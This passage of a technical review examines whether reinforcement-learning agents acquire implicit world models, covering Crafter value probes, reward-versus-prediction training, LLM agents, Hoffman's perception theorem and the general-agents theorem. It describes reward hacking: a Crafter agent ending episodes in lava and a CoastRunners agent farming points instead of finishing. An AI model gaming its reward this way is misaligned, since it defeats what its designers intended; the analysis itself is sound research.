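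The plant test is simple but persuasive, because ripe and unripe plants differ by only one symbol. Ripeness raised the estimate by 0.65 on average, a large part of the reward of 1 for eating the plant.

The researchers also repeated the tests on versions of the agent saved during training. Early results were noisy, and the rankings improved as the agent began to succeed at the achievement being tested. It mined diamonds in 0.7% of episodes after 100 million steps, 14.9% after a billion and 30.5% after 10 billion. This improvement would be expected if the critic learned the condition from whether rewards arrived during training.

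The agents' experiences in training probably explain much of the contrast with CoinRun. A Crafter agent will often come across iron or a diamond before it has the right tool and get no reward, so it has evidence that the object's presence isn't enough. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always by the end wall, so the agent had no experience of one without the other. The Crafter agent also trained for 50 times as many steps and received symbols that identified each object, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied training.

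### The inventory as a record of progress

The Crafter agent also relied on a substitute, in its case the inventory. Each achievement brings reward only once, so the future return depends on which achievements remain. The agent has no memory and can't see a list of them, but it can see its inventory, which usually fills up as the episode goes on.

Naderi and colleagues tested whether the critic uses the inventory this way by taking an early state and a late state from each episode and swapping their inventories. In 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs, the critic gave both states a lower value with the late inventory. That estimate is sensible in normal play, because a player with iron tools has already collected most of the rewards.

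In the swapped early state, however, the estimate is probably wrong. The player suddenly has good tools, but all the rewards it hasn't yet earned are still available, and the tools should make some of them easier to get. The critic has learned to associate a full inventory with little remaining reward, much as CoinRun's critic associated the wall with a reward nearby. The difference is that in ordinary episodes of Crafter, a full inventory never occurs with so much reward remaining, so the mistake appears only when a researcher edits the state.

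This tendency also makes some knowledge harder to detect. Stone is common, and the agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine it, yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone alone. The critic may still have learned that mining stone requires the pickaxe, because the effect of a fuller inventory on the value could outweigh the effect of that knowledge.

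### Why most episodes ended in lava

In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, the agent walked into lava, which ends the episode at once. It did so in 78.0% of the episodes in which it had mined a diamond and 64.2% of the others. The reward function could explain this behavior without reference to feelings, although Naderi and colleagues describe the agent as depressed.

Take an agent at full health that has completed every achievement. It can earn more reward only by regaining health, so it must first lose some. If it loses a point at step D and regains it at a later step U, the two rewards add up to

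−0.1γ^(D−1) + 0.1γ^(U−1)

The discount factor γ is 0.99, so the later gain always counts for less than the earlier loss. If the loss comes at the next step and the gain ten steps after that, the total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ = −0.0096. If recovery takes 50 steps, the total is about −0.04. Such an agent can never expect a positive return from staying alive, and it may lose health that it never recovers. If it lost all nine points, one every ten steps, the total would be −0.62. Lava brings no penalty, so its return is 0.

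Discounting also explains why the agent may give up a reward it could still earn. A diamond it is certain to reach in 300 steps is worth only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, which is less than one health point lost now. This may be why so many episodes without a diamond also ended in lava.

The states just before the agent entered the lava fit this account. In 99.2% of them, its food, water or energy was at 2 or less, so it would soon start to lose health, and in 57.2% its health was still full. The critic's value estimate was negative in 71.8%. That figure is hard to interpret, because an agent that is certain to enter lava on its next move has a true value of about zero. The estimates may include some chance that the agent would stay alive, or they may be inaccurate.

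In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. For this agent, the end of its existence is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. If all other rewards are negative, it will take any action that is certain to end its existence. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, it will avoid such actions. Subtracting the same number from every reward can therefore reverse its behaviour, although such a shift normally makes no difference to what an agent should do. Crafter is close to the negative case late in an episode, when most of the remaining rewards are penalties for losing health.

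A detail of the simulator also seems responsible. Hafner gave death no separate penalty because the reward function already penalises lost health, and listed lava among the ways health can reach zero. By that description, a player at full health should lose 0.9 by stepping into lava, more than the 0.62 it would lose by slow starvation in the example above. But in the version Naderi and colleagues used, lava ended the episode with no negative reward.

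When they trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, it stopped ending its episodes in lava. It also did much better at mining diamonds and eating plants, the two achievements that had given the first agent trouble. The penalty works because it makes delaying death worthwhile. In the starvation example, the agent dies after about 80 steps, when discounting has reduced the penalty to 2 × 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.90, so the total is about −1.5, compared with −2 for entering lava immediately. They trained only one agent of each kind, but they altered only the reward and the behavior changed clearly, which is good evidence that the reward was the cause.

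The lava deaths are a case of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a well-known earlier example from the racing game CoastRunners, where an agent earned a high score from targets along the course without finishing the race. The reverse happened in CoinRun, where the designers had correctly specified what they wanted, but the agent did badly by that standard once the coin moved.

### What correct rankings show about the agent's knowledge

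The rankings show that the value function reflects some facts about what actions can achieve, such as that a ripe plant is ready to eat. They are good evidence that an agent's values track what matters for reward. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model, but the rankings don't show that it approximates the transition function.

Two environments can be value equivalent and still differ. If a mined diamond left sand behind instead of grass, and this never affected later rewards, a perfect critic's values would stay the same. A later section covers methods that recover more of an environment's dynamics from an agent's values. The critic's estimates also depend on how this agent plays. A low value for a distant diamond may mean that the diamond is out of reach, or only that this agent usually enters lava before getting there.

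The tests are limited evidence even about values, because the researchers chose the expected rankings and took most of the states from moments just before a success. The diamond result therefore covers only a diamond directly in front of the agent and does not show whether the critic can tell that a more distant one is within reach.

They also tested only the critic. In CoinRun, the critic and the policy had learned different things, so the Crafter agent's policy may not distinguish a diamond that it can mine from one that it can't. Making that distinction would also help the policy less than the critic. Nothing happens when a player without an iron pickaxe tries to mine a diamond, so a policy that tried to mine every diamond it faced would lose little more than a move each time.

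## Reward compared with prediction as the training signal

An agent that learns only from reward gets little training signal about facts that never affect its reward. Training a network to predict its observations provides a signal at every step, rewarded or not. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, compares the two signals on a simulated jet engine.

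### An engine with hidden wear

The simulator, TurboSens, tracks the engine's gradual wear and its fouling, which is the buildup of dust and deposits on its parts. Until the agent's maintenance actions clear the fouling, it masks the wear. The agent can't observe wear or fouling directly and receives only noisy sensor readings, taken under several operating conditions.

One network learned from reward through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common model-free algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The encoder, the part of the network that turns readings into an internal list of numbers, is trained only on this objective.

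Another network learned through JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which uses no reward. The network encodes some observations, predicts the encodings of others, such as later ones, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Because it predicts encodings instead of raw readings, its encoder can ignore unpredictable sensor noise.

Probes compared both encoders with the simulator's record of engine fouling and wear. The reward-trained encoder tracked fouling, which the policy has to react to, but discarded wear. The prediction-trained encoder recovered wear better but was insensitive to fouling. One plausible reason is that wear changes slowly, so knowing it helps predict readings far ahead, while fouling drops suddenly whenever the agent cleans the engine.

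The best method used the signals in sequence. The researchers trained the encoder on prediction, froze it, and then trained a policy on it with PPO. This earned as much of the default reward as PPO alone and recovered the wear better, and the encoder could be reused for other tasks. It is a little odd that the policy did so well with an encoder that hardly registers fouling. Perhaps the encoder kept some information about fouling that the probe missed, or perhaps the default reward doesn't require tracking fouling closely.

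### When the reward depends on the hidden state

An agent may also fail to learn a hidden state it needs. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. In the parity task, the machine reads 0s and 1s, and its state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent picks about half the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and gets a reward of 1 if the final number of 1s is even.

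The best possible success rate is 75%. An agent that knows the state always wins when it controls the last symbol, and wins half the time when that symbol is chosen at random. Each case has probability 0.5, so the rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best possible rate.

Allchin's network had a memory, and it learned to track the true states perfectly when they were its training targets. It learned much less about them from reward. With a weak learning algorithm, it scored 0.66, and a probe for the state did no better than guessing. With PPO, it scored about 0.8, and the probe beat guessing by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with about 46 for the network trained on the true states.

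Parity is hard because no symbol lets the agent start afresh. If it misses a single 1, it is wrong from then on. Allchin calls such machines permutation automata, since no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. Agents failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata that Allchin had held back for testing, and in those 86 they usually earned little reward as well. They rarely earned high reward without learning the state, so in these tasks that shortcut was less of a danger than plain failure to learn.

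Allchin added potential-based shaping, using the best achievable success rate in each state as its potential, so the agent got immediate feedback on whether a symbol had helped. The probe's advantage over guessing on parity rose to 30 points, about the same as when the agent also trained directly on the true state. Reward itself was therefore not the problem, but the designer needs to know the states to calculate the potentials.

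Prediction doesn't require that knowledge, but it works only if the observations reveal something about the state. Training the agent to predict the symbols in the parity task added nothing. In a harder task, where the state is a remainder after division by 5, Allchin gave the agent an extra symbol at each step, which identified the state 10% of the time and was otherwise random. The results show how much came from the extra symbols themselves:

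| Training in the remainder task | Share of best possible score | Probe's advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, with extra symbols | 0.90 | 38 points |
| Reward and prediction of the extra symbols | 0.93 | 47 points |

When the extra symbols were pure noise, the probe's advantage was only 14 points, so most of the improvement came from better observations. Prediction helped more on episodes longer than those in training, raising the score from 0.61 to 0.80.

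### Hiding observations from the agent

Reward can also produce a predictive model if the agent needs one. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) created this need by hiding most of the agent's observations from it, a method they call observational dropout.

The agent has two networks, a policy and a model. The model takes an observation and an action and produces a made-up next observation. At each step, the policy receives the real observation with probability p. Otherwise it receives the model's output, generated from the previous observation the policy received, whether real or made-up. The observations aren't labeled as real or made-up. Both networks train on total reward alone, and no part of the training compares the made-up observations with the real ones. The model improves only because inaccurate observations lead the policy to choose actions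 that earn less reward.

One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. The agent could still do this when it saw a real observation only once every ten steps on average (p = 10%). At 5% it succeeded about half the time. To find out what the model had learned, the team trained new policies entirely inside it and then tried them on the real task. Many of the policies from models trained at low p could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. When real observations were frequent, the agent didn't need a model and didn't develop a useful one.

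The models had systematic errors. In one, the pole came to rest at a slant instead of upright. This error did little harm during training, because keeping a nearly upright pole in place is easy and an occasional real observation is enough to correct the policy. The policy relied on the model for the swing itself, which is harder.

Models trained on other tasks had similar gaps. On a grid with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model correctly predicted how the view shifts when the agent moves down or right, but not when it moves in the other directions. In a racing game, a model trained with p = 10% predicted the car's small movements and some upcoming bends. It also predicted a bend that wasn't there, until a real image corrected the error, and it tended not to predict the car's forward motion when no turn was in view.

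Freeman and colleagues also give an extreme example. To balance a pole that is already upright, one can pick almost any set of equations for its motion, work out a controller for those equations, and use it on the real pole. It will often work although the equations are badly wrong. So even the success of a policy trained inside a model is poor evidence that the model is accurate. (The designers of MuZero, an agent that a later section covers, deliberately trained its model without asking it to reproduce observations.)

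A model trained explicitly to predict, with 120 units like the team's model, produced policies that averaged 274 when moved to the real pole. Some of the models trained on reward did better. With 1,200 units, the prediction-trained model reached 430 and the reward-trained models lost their advantage. A small model can't represent everything, and training on reward can help it keep what matters for the task.

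### Language models that predict what their actions do

The usual way to train a language model as an agent is to let it attempt a task and reward it at the end if it succeeds. The model takes the environment's replies as input for its next action but doesn't learn to predict them. Several projects in 2026 also trained models to predict these replies.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does so before the model trains on task reward. The model first collects experience by attempting tasks. It then goes back over each step, reasons about what its action will do, and writes out the reply it expects. A separate program turns the expected and actual replies into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that reflect their meaning. The distance between them is

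d = 1 − (cosine similarity of the two embeddings)

and the model earns 1 if d is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. Prediction here is itself a reinforcement learning task, with accuracy as the reward. The researchers also discarded most of the steps that were very easy to predict.

They tested small open models in two environments. In ALFWorld, a text game, the agent finds and handles household objects. In τ²-Bench, it acts as a customer service worker who can look things up and change records. These are the average success rates:

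| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction of the exact wording | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Prediction of the meaning | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Exact wording, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Meaning, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Training with both prediction of meaning and task reward scored 6.9 points higher in ALFWorld and 5.7 points higher in τ²-Bench than training with task reward alone. On the ALFWorld tasks least like those in training, the gain was 10.9 points. To check that the model hadn't just learned to write in the right format, the researchers trained a version on the same data with a reward for format only. It scored 15.1% in ALFWorld and 32.2% in τ²-Bench, barely better than no training. Learning to predict also made the agent's choices more sensible, cutting the share of invalid tool requests in τ²-Bench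 from 24.9% to 8.8%. But a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, struggled to turn what it learned about τ²-Bench into better decisions.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, combined both objectives in a single stage. Their agents type commands into a computer terminal, and training reduces the sum

total loss = loss for the task reward + 0.05 × error in predicting the terminal's output

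An agent learns little from the reward on a failed attempt, and one model often failed more than 85% of its attempts. Even when an attempt fails, the terminal's output shows what each command did.

Their experiment also offers evidence on whether reward teaches an agent about its environment. Reward alone raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on 100 new tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, but it hardly changed how accurately models predicted the terminal's output when Shrivastava and colleagues tested them on 2,168 runs by another agent. Adding the prediction objective cut a 14-billion-parameter model's prediction error on the new tasks from 0.24 to 0.07, which corresponds to raising its typical probability for each correct piece of text from about 79% to 93%. These models had already been trained on a lot of text about terminals, so reward may have taught them less than it would teach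 an agent that started from nothing.

The added objective further raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on the 100 new tasks, to 63.7%. On TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public test, it roughly doubled both models' success rates, from 2.70% to 5.17% and from 5.17% to 10.79%. These rates reflect small numbers of successes. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the smaller model went from 12 successes to 23. A model that had already been trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations went from 34 successes to 35.

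When prediction was given a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.05, training could collapse into runs whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. Results also depend on what the agent predicts. In *Agentic World Models*, Wolfe describes a follow-up in which agents learned an obscure programming language. They did better when they predicted only the results of running code, and not the manual pages they looked up, which a model can memorise. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) reports that a method that concentrates on what matters for decisions gained up to 6.3 points over ordinary next-observation prediction.

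An agent's experience also limits what it can learn from prediction. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore a version of Crafter with no task reward, driven by motives such as seeking out whatever their model predicted badly. They then trained policies inside the resulting models. The best policy reached 51% of the return of an agent that had used the game's reward throughout. Without a reward for finding diamonds, an agent may seldom get far enough to learn how mining them works. In simpler body-control tasks, many of the policies matched the reward-trained agent.

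### Fitness beats truth

Freeman and colleagues were inspired by evolution, which produced brains that model the world without directly rewarding prediction. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a more sceptical lesson from evolution. He argues that natural selection favours perceptions that help an animal survive and reproduce, and that these need not resemble the world at all. The best-known argument for this view is a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues.

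The theorem assumes that each state of the world has a fitness value, a number for how much it benefits the animal. The animal receives signals that only partly identify the state. It knows how likely each state is and how likely each state is to produce each signal. Two strategies then compete for resources:

- The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
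- The "fitness-only" strategy averages fitness over all the states that could lie behind a signal, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

The paper's example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The first is rare, with a probability of 1/7, and the others have 3/7 each. Signal A appears with probability 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4 for the three foods, and signal B appears the rest of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

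| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5.0 |
| Signal B | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

The most probable food is worth 4 under signal A and 3 under signal B, so the truth strategy chooses A and gets 5.0 on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses B and gets 6.6 on average, because B is more likely than A to mean the excellent food.

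By definition, no strategy can get a higher average from its first choice than fitness-only does. The truth strategy can therefore hold its own only when both make the same first choice. Prakash and colleagues estimate how often this happens over all possible fitness functions and probabilities, and conclude that with n possible signals, fitness-only strictly dominates with a probability of at least

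(n − 3)/(n − 1)

This is 78% for ten signals and approaches 100% as n grows. The estimate makes the strong assumption that any pairing of the strategies' choices is equally likely. If the animal's senses are precise enough that each signal nearly always comes from one state, the average is close to that state's fitness, and the strategies will usually agree.

The losing strategy also probably does not deserve the name "truth". Both animals know the probabilities in the table, but the truth strategy uses only the largest in each row, while the fitness-only strategy uses all of them. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that if the animal really performs the fitness-only calculation, then "fitness needs truth". The theorem supports Hoffman's conclusion only if the animal can get the averages without knowing the probabilities.

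Reinforcement learning offers such a shortcut, because those averages are Q-values. An agent could learn 5.0 and 6.6 by trial and error without knowing anything about foods. Suppose the best food then goes bad and is now worth 2. An animal that knows the probabilities can immediately work out that A is now worth 3.6 and B is worth 3.0, so it should switch to A. An animal with only the old averages keeps choosing B until experience corrects it. Prakash and colleagues say the theorem also covers changing fitness functions, since fitness-only still wins at each moment. That is true of an animal that recalculates, but recalculating requires knowledge of the world.

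### Many goals and one set of senses

A better case for Hoffman's view is that an animal able to tell apart only a few kinds of situation should keep the distinctions that affect its payoff. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which the agent must name the left digit. An agent that only separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 keeps one bit of information and is always right. An agent that confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states keeps 1.5 bits on average, yet is right only 75% of the time.

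Once the task of naming the right digit is added, an agent that was rewarded for ignoring half of its world needs to know all of it. Of the 15 possible ways to group the four states, only the one that keeps all of them apart allows perfect answers to both tasks.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues made this the main reply to Hoffman in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). They argue that a branch looks the same whether a person wants it as firewood, a weapon or a walking stick. If perception is fixed and goals vary, accurate perception should be the most useful.

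Berke and colleagues tested the idea in simulated evolution. A resource came in 11 quantities, and each animal saw every quantity as red or green. In each round, the animal knew the current payoff for every quantity, worked out which colour was worth more on average, and picked something of that colour. Animals that collected more had more offspring, with occasional mutations in how they saw. Berke and colleagues counted a perception as accurate if it preserved the order of the quantities, with all the reds on one side and all the greens on the other. About 1% of the 2,048 possible perceptions meet this criterion.

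An accurate perception was the most common at the end of only 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The perception that usually won split the quantities almost evenly into low and high.

This accuracy is modest, since an animal that can tell only low from high knows very little about a resource. The result also depends on the kind of goals. Berke and colleagues used smooth payoff functions, in which similar quantities usually have similar payoffs, so it helps to perceive nearby quantities as similar. If payoffs varied randomly with quantity, representing the order of quantities would be of no particular use. Having many goals favours an accurate representation of what those goals have in common, and the next section covers a theorem that makes this link exact for agents.

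Berke and colleagues accept that the argument would not apply to perception that changed with each goal. Whether a trained agent's perception changes in this way depends on how the agent is designed. The frozen encoder in TurboSens has to serve every later task unchanged, whereas a network trained afresh for each reward can keep only what that reward requires. Even training on reward would favor keeping information about wear if a second task depended on it. That may not be enough for the encoder to learn it, since most of Allchin's agents failed to learn a state on which their entire reward depended.

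## Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, animals with many goals usually evolved more accurate perception. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger link for artificial agents. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment, its policy contains an approximation of the environment's transition function. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can recover that approximation, without looking inside its network or knowing how it was trained.

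Richens and colleagues recover a model of the environment from an agent's policy and goals. Their result complements two better-known problems: planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a model.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities never change and the agent observes the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other. There is no reward function and no discounting. The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives its current goal as an input, and it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

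The simplest goals consist of some desired states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer.

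The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent, and for every goal of depth n or less it must satisfy

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, each within some error ε of the true value.

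### Two bets on a slippery floor

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. An example can use the small maze from the first section, where the robot slips on one move in five and stays where it was, except that reaching the goal square no longer ends the episode. A researcher wants to infer from the robot's choices the probability that a move to the right succeeds from the middle row, second column. The true probability is 0.8.

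The researcher gives the robot a composite goal with two alternatives:

- Start by moving up. Then go to the square and try the move ten times, with **at most k** successes.
- Start by moving down. Then go to the square and try the move ten times, with **more than k** successes.

Between attempts, the robot returns to the square. It has no time limit and can reach every square from every other, so it always gets back if it keeps trying. Its chance of success therefore depends only on the ten attempts. The opening move doesn't affect that chance, but it commits the robot to one of the bets. The researcher can therefore see which bet the robot chose from its opening move, without having it make the ten attempts.

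| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.1% | 87.9% | Down |
| 7 | 32.2% | 67.8% | Down |
| 8 | 62.4% | 37.6% | Up |
| 9 | 89.3% | 10.7% | Up |

As the researcher raises k from zero, a robot with a failure rate of zero switches from down to up at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10 = 0.8. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, so the estimate from N attempts is wrong by at most 1/N.

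A less reliable robot may switch at the wrong point, but its failure rate limits how large the error can be. With a failure rate of 0.4, it may choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 8, the ratio of the two probabilities is 37.6/62.4, or just over 0.60, so the robot may still move down, and the estimate could be 0.9. At k = 7, the ratio is 0.48, so the robot has to choose correctly, and the estimate can't fall below 0.8.

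To recover the whole transition function, the researcher repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

### How accurate the recovered model is

A bet on N attempts has depth 2N + 1. The opening move is one sub-goal, and each attempt adds two more, one for getting to the square and trying the move and one for the outcome. Theorem 1 states that for an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1, the estimate of a transition probability P satisfies

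error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, depth 51 gives an error of √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Depth 201 gives √(0.5/200) = 0.05, so halving the error takes about four times the depth. A failure rate of 0.75 doubles the error at any depth. Even an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as it could must therefore contain an accurate model, if it keeps up that rate on very long goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than in this formula, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

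If an outcome is certain or impossible, P(1 − P) is zero, so the error is too. In the original maze, where moves never slip, the researcher could recover all 36 entries of the transition table exactly from an agent with any failure rate below 1.

The bound is less useful for rare events. For a probability of 0.01 at depth 51, it is √(0.0198/50), or about 0.02, twice the probability itself. At depth 51 the agent has 25 attempts, and there is a 78% chance that a 1% event never happens in 25 attempts. The agent should therefore bet on "at most k" even when k is zero, and an agent that considered the event impossible would make the same bets. It takes 69 attempts, or depth 139, before a 1% event changes any of these choices. An agent can thus be good at fairly long goals without having learned about rare events, which may be the ones that matter most for a car.

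### Agents that only want the next step

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that this isn't just a weakness of their proof for agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly for every such goal, nobody can work out any limits on the transition probabilities from its policy.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. No action is better than any other, so an agent that always takes the same one is optimal, whatever the probability of a given outcome. Because the agent's choices don't depend on that probability, they can't be used to infer it.

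In an ordinary environment, a short-sighted agent's choices reveal how its actions rank, but not the probability that any of them will succeed. If it moves up when its goal is to reach a certain square next, then moving up is at least as likely to get it there as any other action. The robot in the maze could use its first move to choose a bet about a later move. An agent that cares only about the next state can't do this, because its first action also has to produce the outcome.

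### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps.

The experiment used a simpler form of the bets. In the slippery maze, a robot offered a bet on either ten successful moves in a row (probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107) or one slip (probability 0.2) should choose the slip. If the alternative is two slips in a row (probability 0.04), it should choose the ten successes. Together, these choices imply that the probability of a successful move, P, is between 0.755 and 0.835. The method then solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^1.5, using an exponent halfway between those for one slip and two, and gets an estimate of 0.79.

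These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals hardly reduce the error, but more experience still does. The remaining error probably comes from what the agents had learned rather than from the questions, because an agent that has tried each action in each state only about five times can't estimate the probabilities well.

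All the agents violated the theorem's main assumption. Each failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, because the agents did well on average. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the models' error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as it does in the theorem.

The experiment is good evidence that the method can tolerate agents that perform unevenly. But these agents were model-based, and the researchers recovered each agent's explicit model without looking at it, so the experiment isn't evidence that agents acquire world models without anyone building them in. The claim that a model-free agent must also contain a model rests on the proof.

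### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some trade-offs.

A randomised agent can avoid committing itself. If it flips a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", it wins exactly half the time whatever the true probability is. No agent can win more than all the time, so on these bets the coin-flipper has a failure rate of at most 0.5 without knowing anything. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and looks at which opening move the agent makes more often. The bound for N attempts becomes

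error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

The two formulas give these limits on the error:

| True probability | Failure rate | Depth | Agent that never randomises | Randomised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 51 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 51 | 0.20 | no guarantee |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

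Randomising makes the guarantee weaker, but it doesn't let a capable agent avoid learning about its environment.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. According to the theorem, the agent must encode the true transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the bets require almost no skill after the opening move. With no time limit, an agent that acts at random will eventually reach the right square and try the right move as often as necessary, so it only has to know which bet is more likely to win. It may not even be able to tell that it has won. Such an agent could not have learned the probabilities from its observations, so its training would have to include some other signal, such as a report of whether it had succeeded.

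The result also depends on goals being defined in terms of the true states. If they are defined in terms of observations instead, and all states look alike, the best policy is the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody can recover them from it. A blind navigation agent or a robot with a camera falls between these extremes, and Cifuentes leaves open which transitions its choices would reveal. A time penalty might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good way to win a bet.

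The 2026 paper strengthens the original theorem in another respect. A goal such as "at most 12 successes in 25 attempts" covers many exact sequences of successes and failures, and the two bets together cover all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sequences. Cifuentes proved that goals with only two sequences are enough, much like the choice between ten successes and two slips. The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n. So even a much less general agent must contain a world model.

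### Brooks and the world as its own model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. He built mobile robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of a central internal map, and wanted them to work just as well when people walked through the room or moved the furniture. Checking the sensors again takes less work than maintaining a map, which can go out of date. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to the broader hope that all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, without the agent learning a model.

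In the bets, the robot's sensors can't detect at the start how often it will slip, and its first move already counts as its choice. If it could try the move a few times before choosing, it wouldn't need to know the slip rate beforehand. The theorem therefore concerns agents that have to get a new goal right on the first attempt. Richens and colleagues accept that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent will have to learn partly while it acts, which is closer to what Brooks had in mind.

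The theorem also doesn't apply to the kind of robot Brooks built, which had a fixed set of behaviours and couldn't take on arbitrary sequences of goals. Brooks objected mainly to explicit models that a planner consults, and a policy can contain all the information in a transition function without including such a model. The real disagreement is about future robots, because Brooks thought his approach could eventually cover the whole of intelligence. If it did, a researcher could work out how the environment behaves from the resulting robot's policy, whatever the robot's design.

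Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The first claim follows if "model-free" means that the finished agent contains no model. But that doesn't mean designers should stop using model-free training, which may still be a practical way to produce an agent with an implicit model, since the Sokoban player acquired part of one this way.

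### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events in a system to control the outcome. They counted regulation as successful if the entropy of the outcomes was as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and is zero if the same thing always happens.

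Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator of this kind responds to each event in the system with one action. If a regulator's responses to the same event led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by more often choosing the response that led to the more common one, so it wouldn't be optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to an event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of those responses. Conant and Ashby called this rule assigning an action to each event a model of the system. They inferred that the brain must also learn by forming models of its environment.

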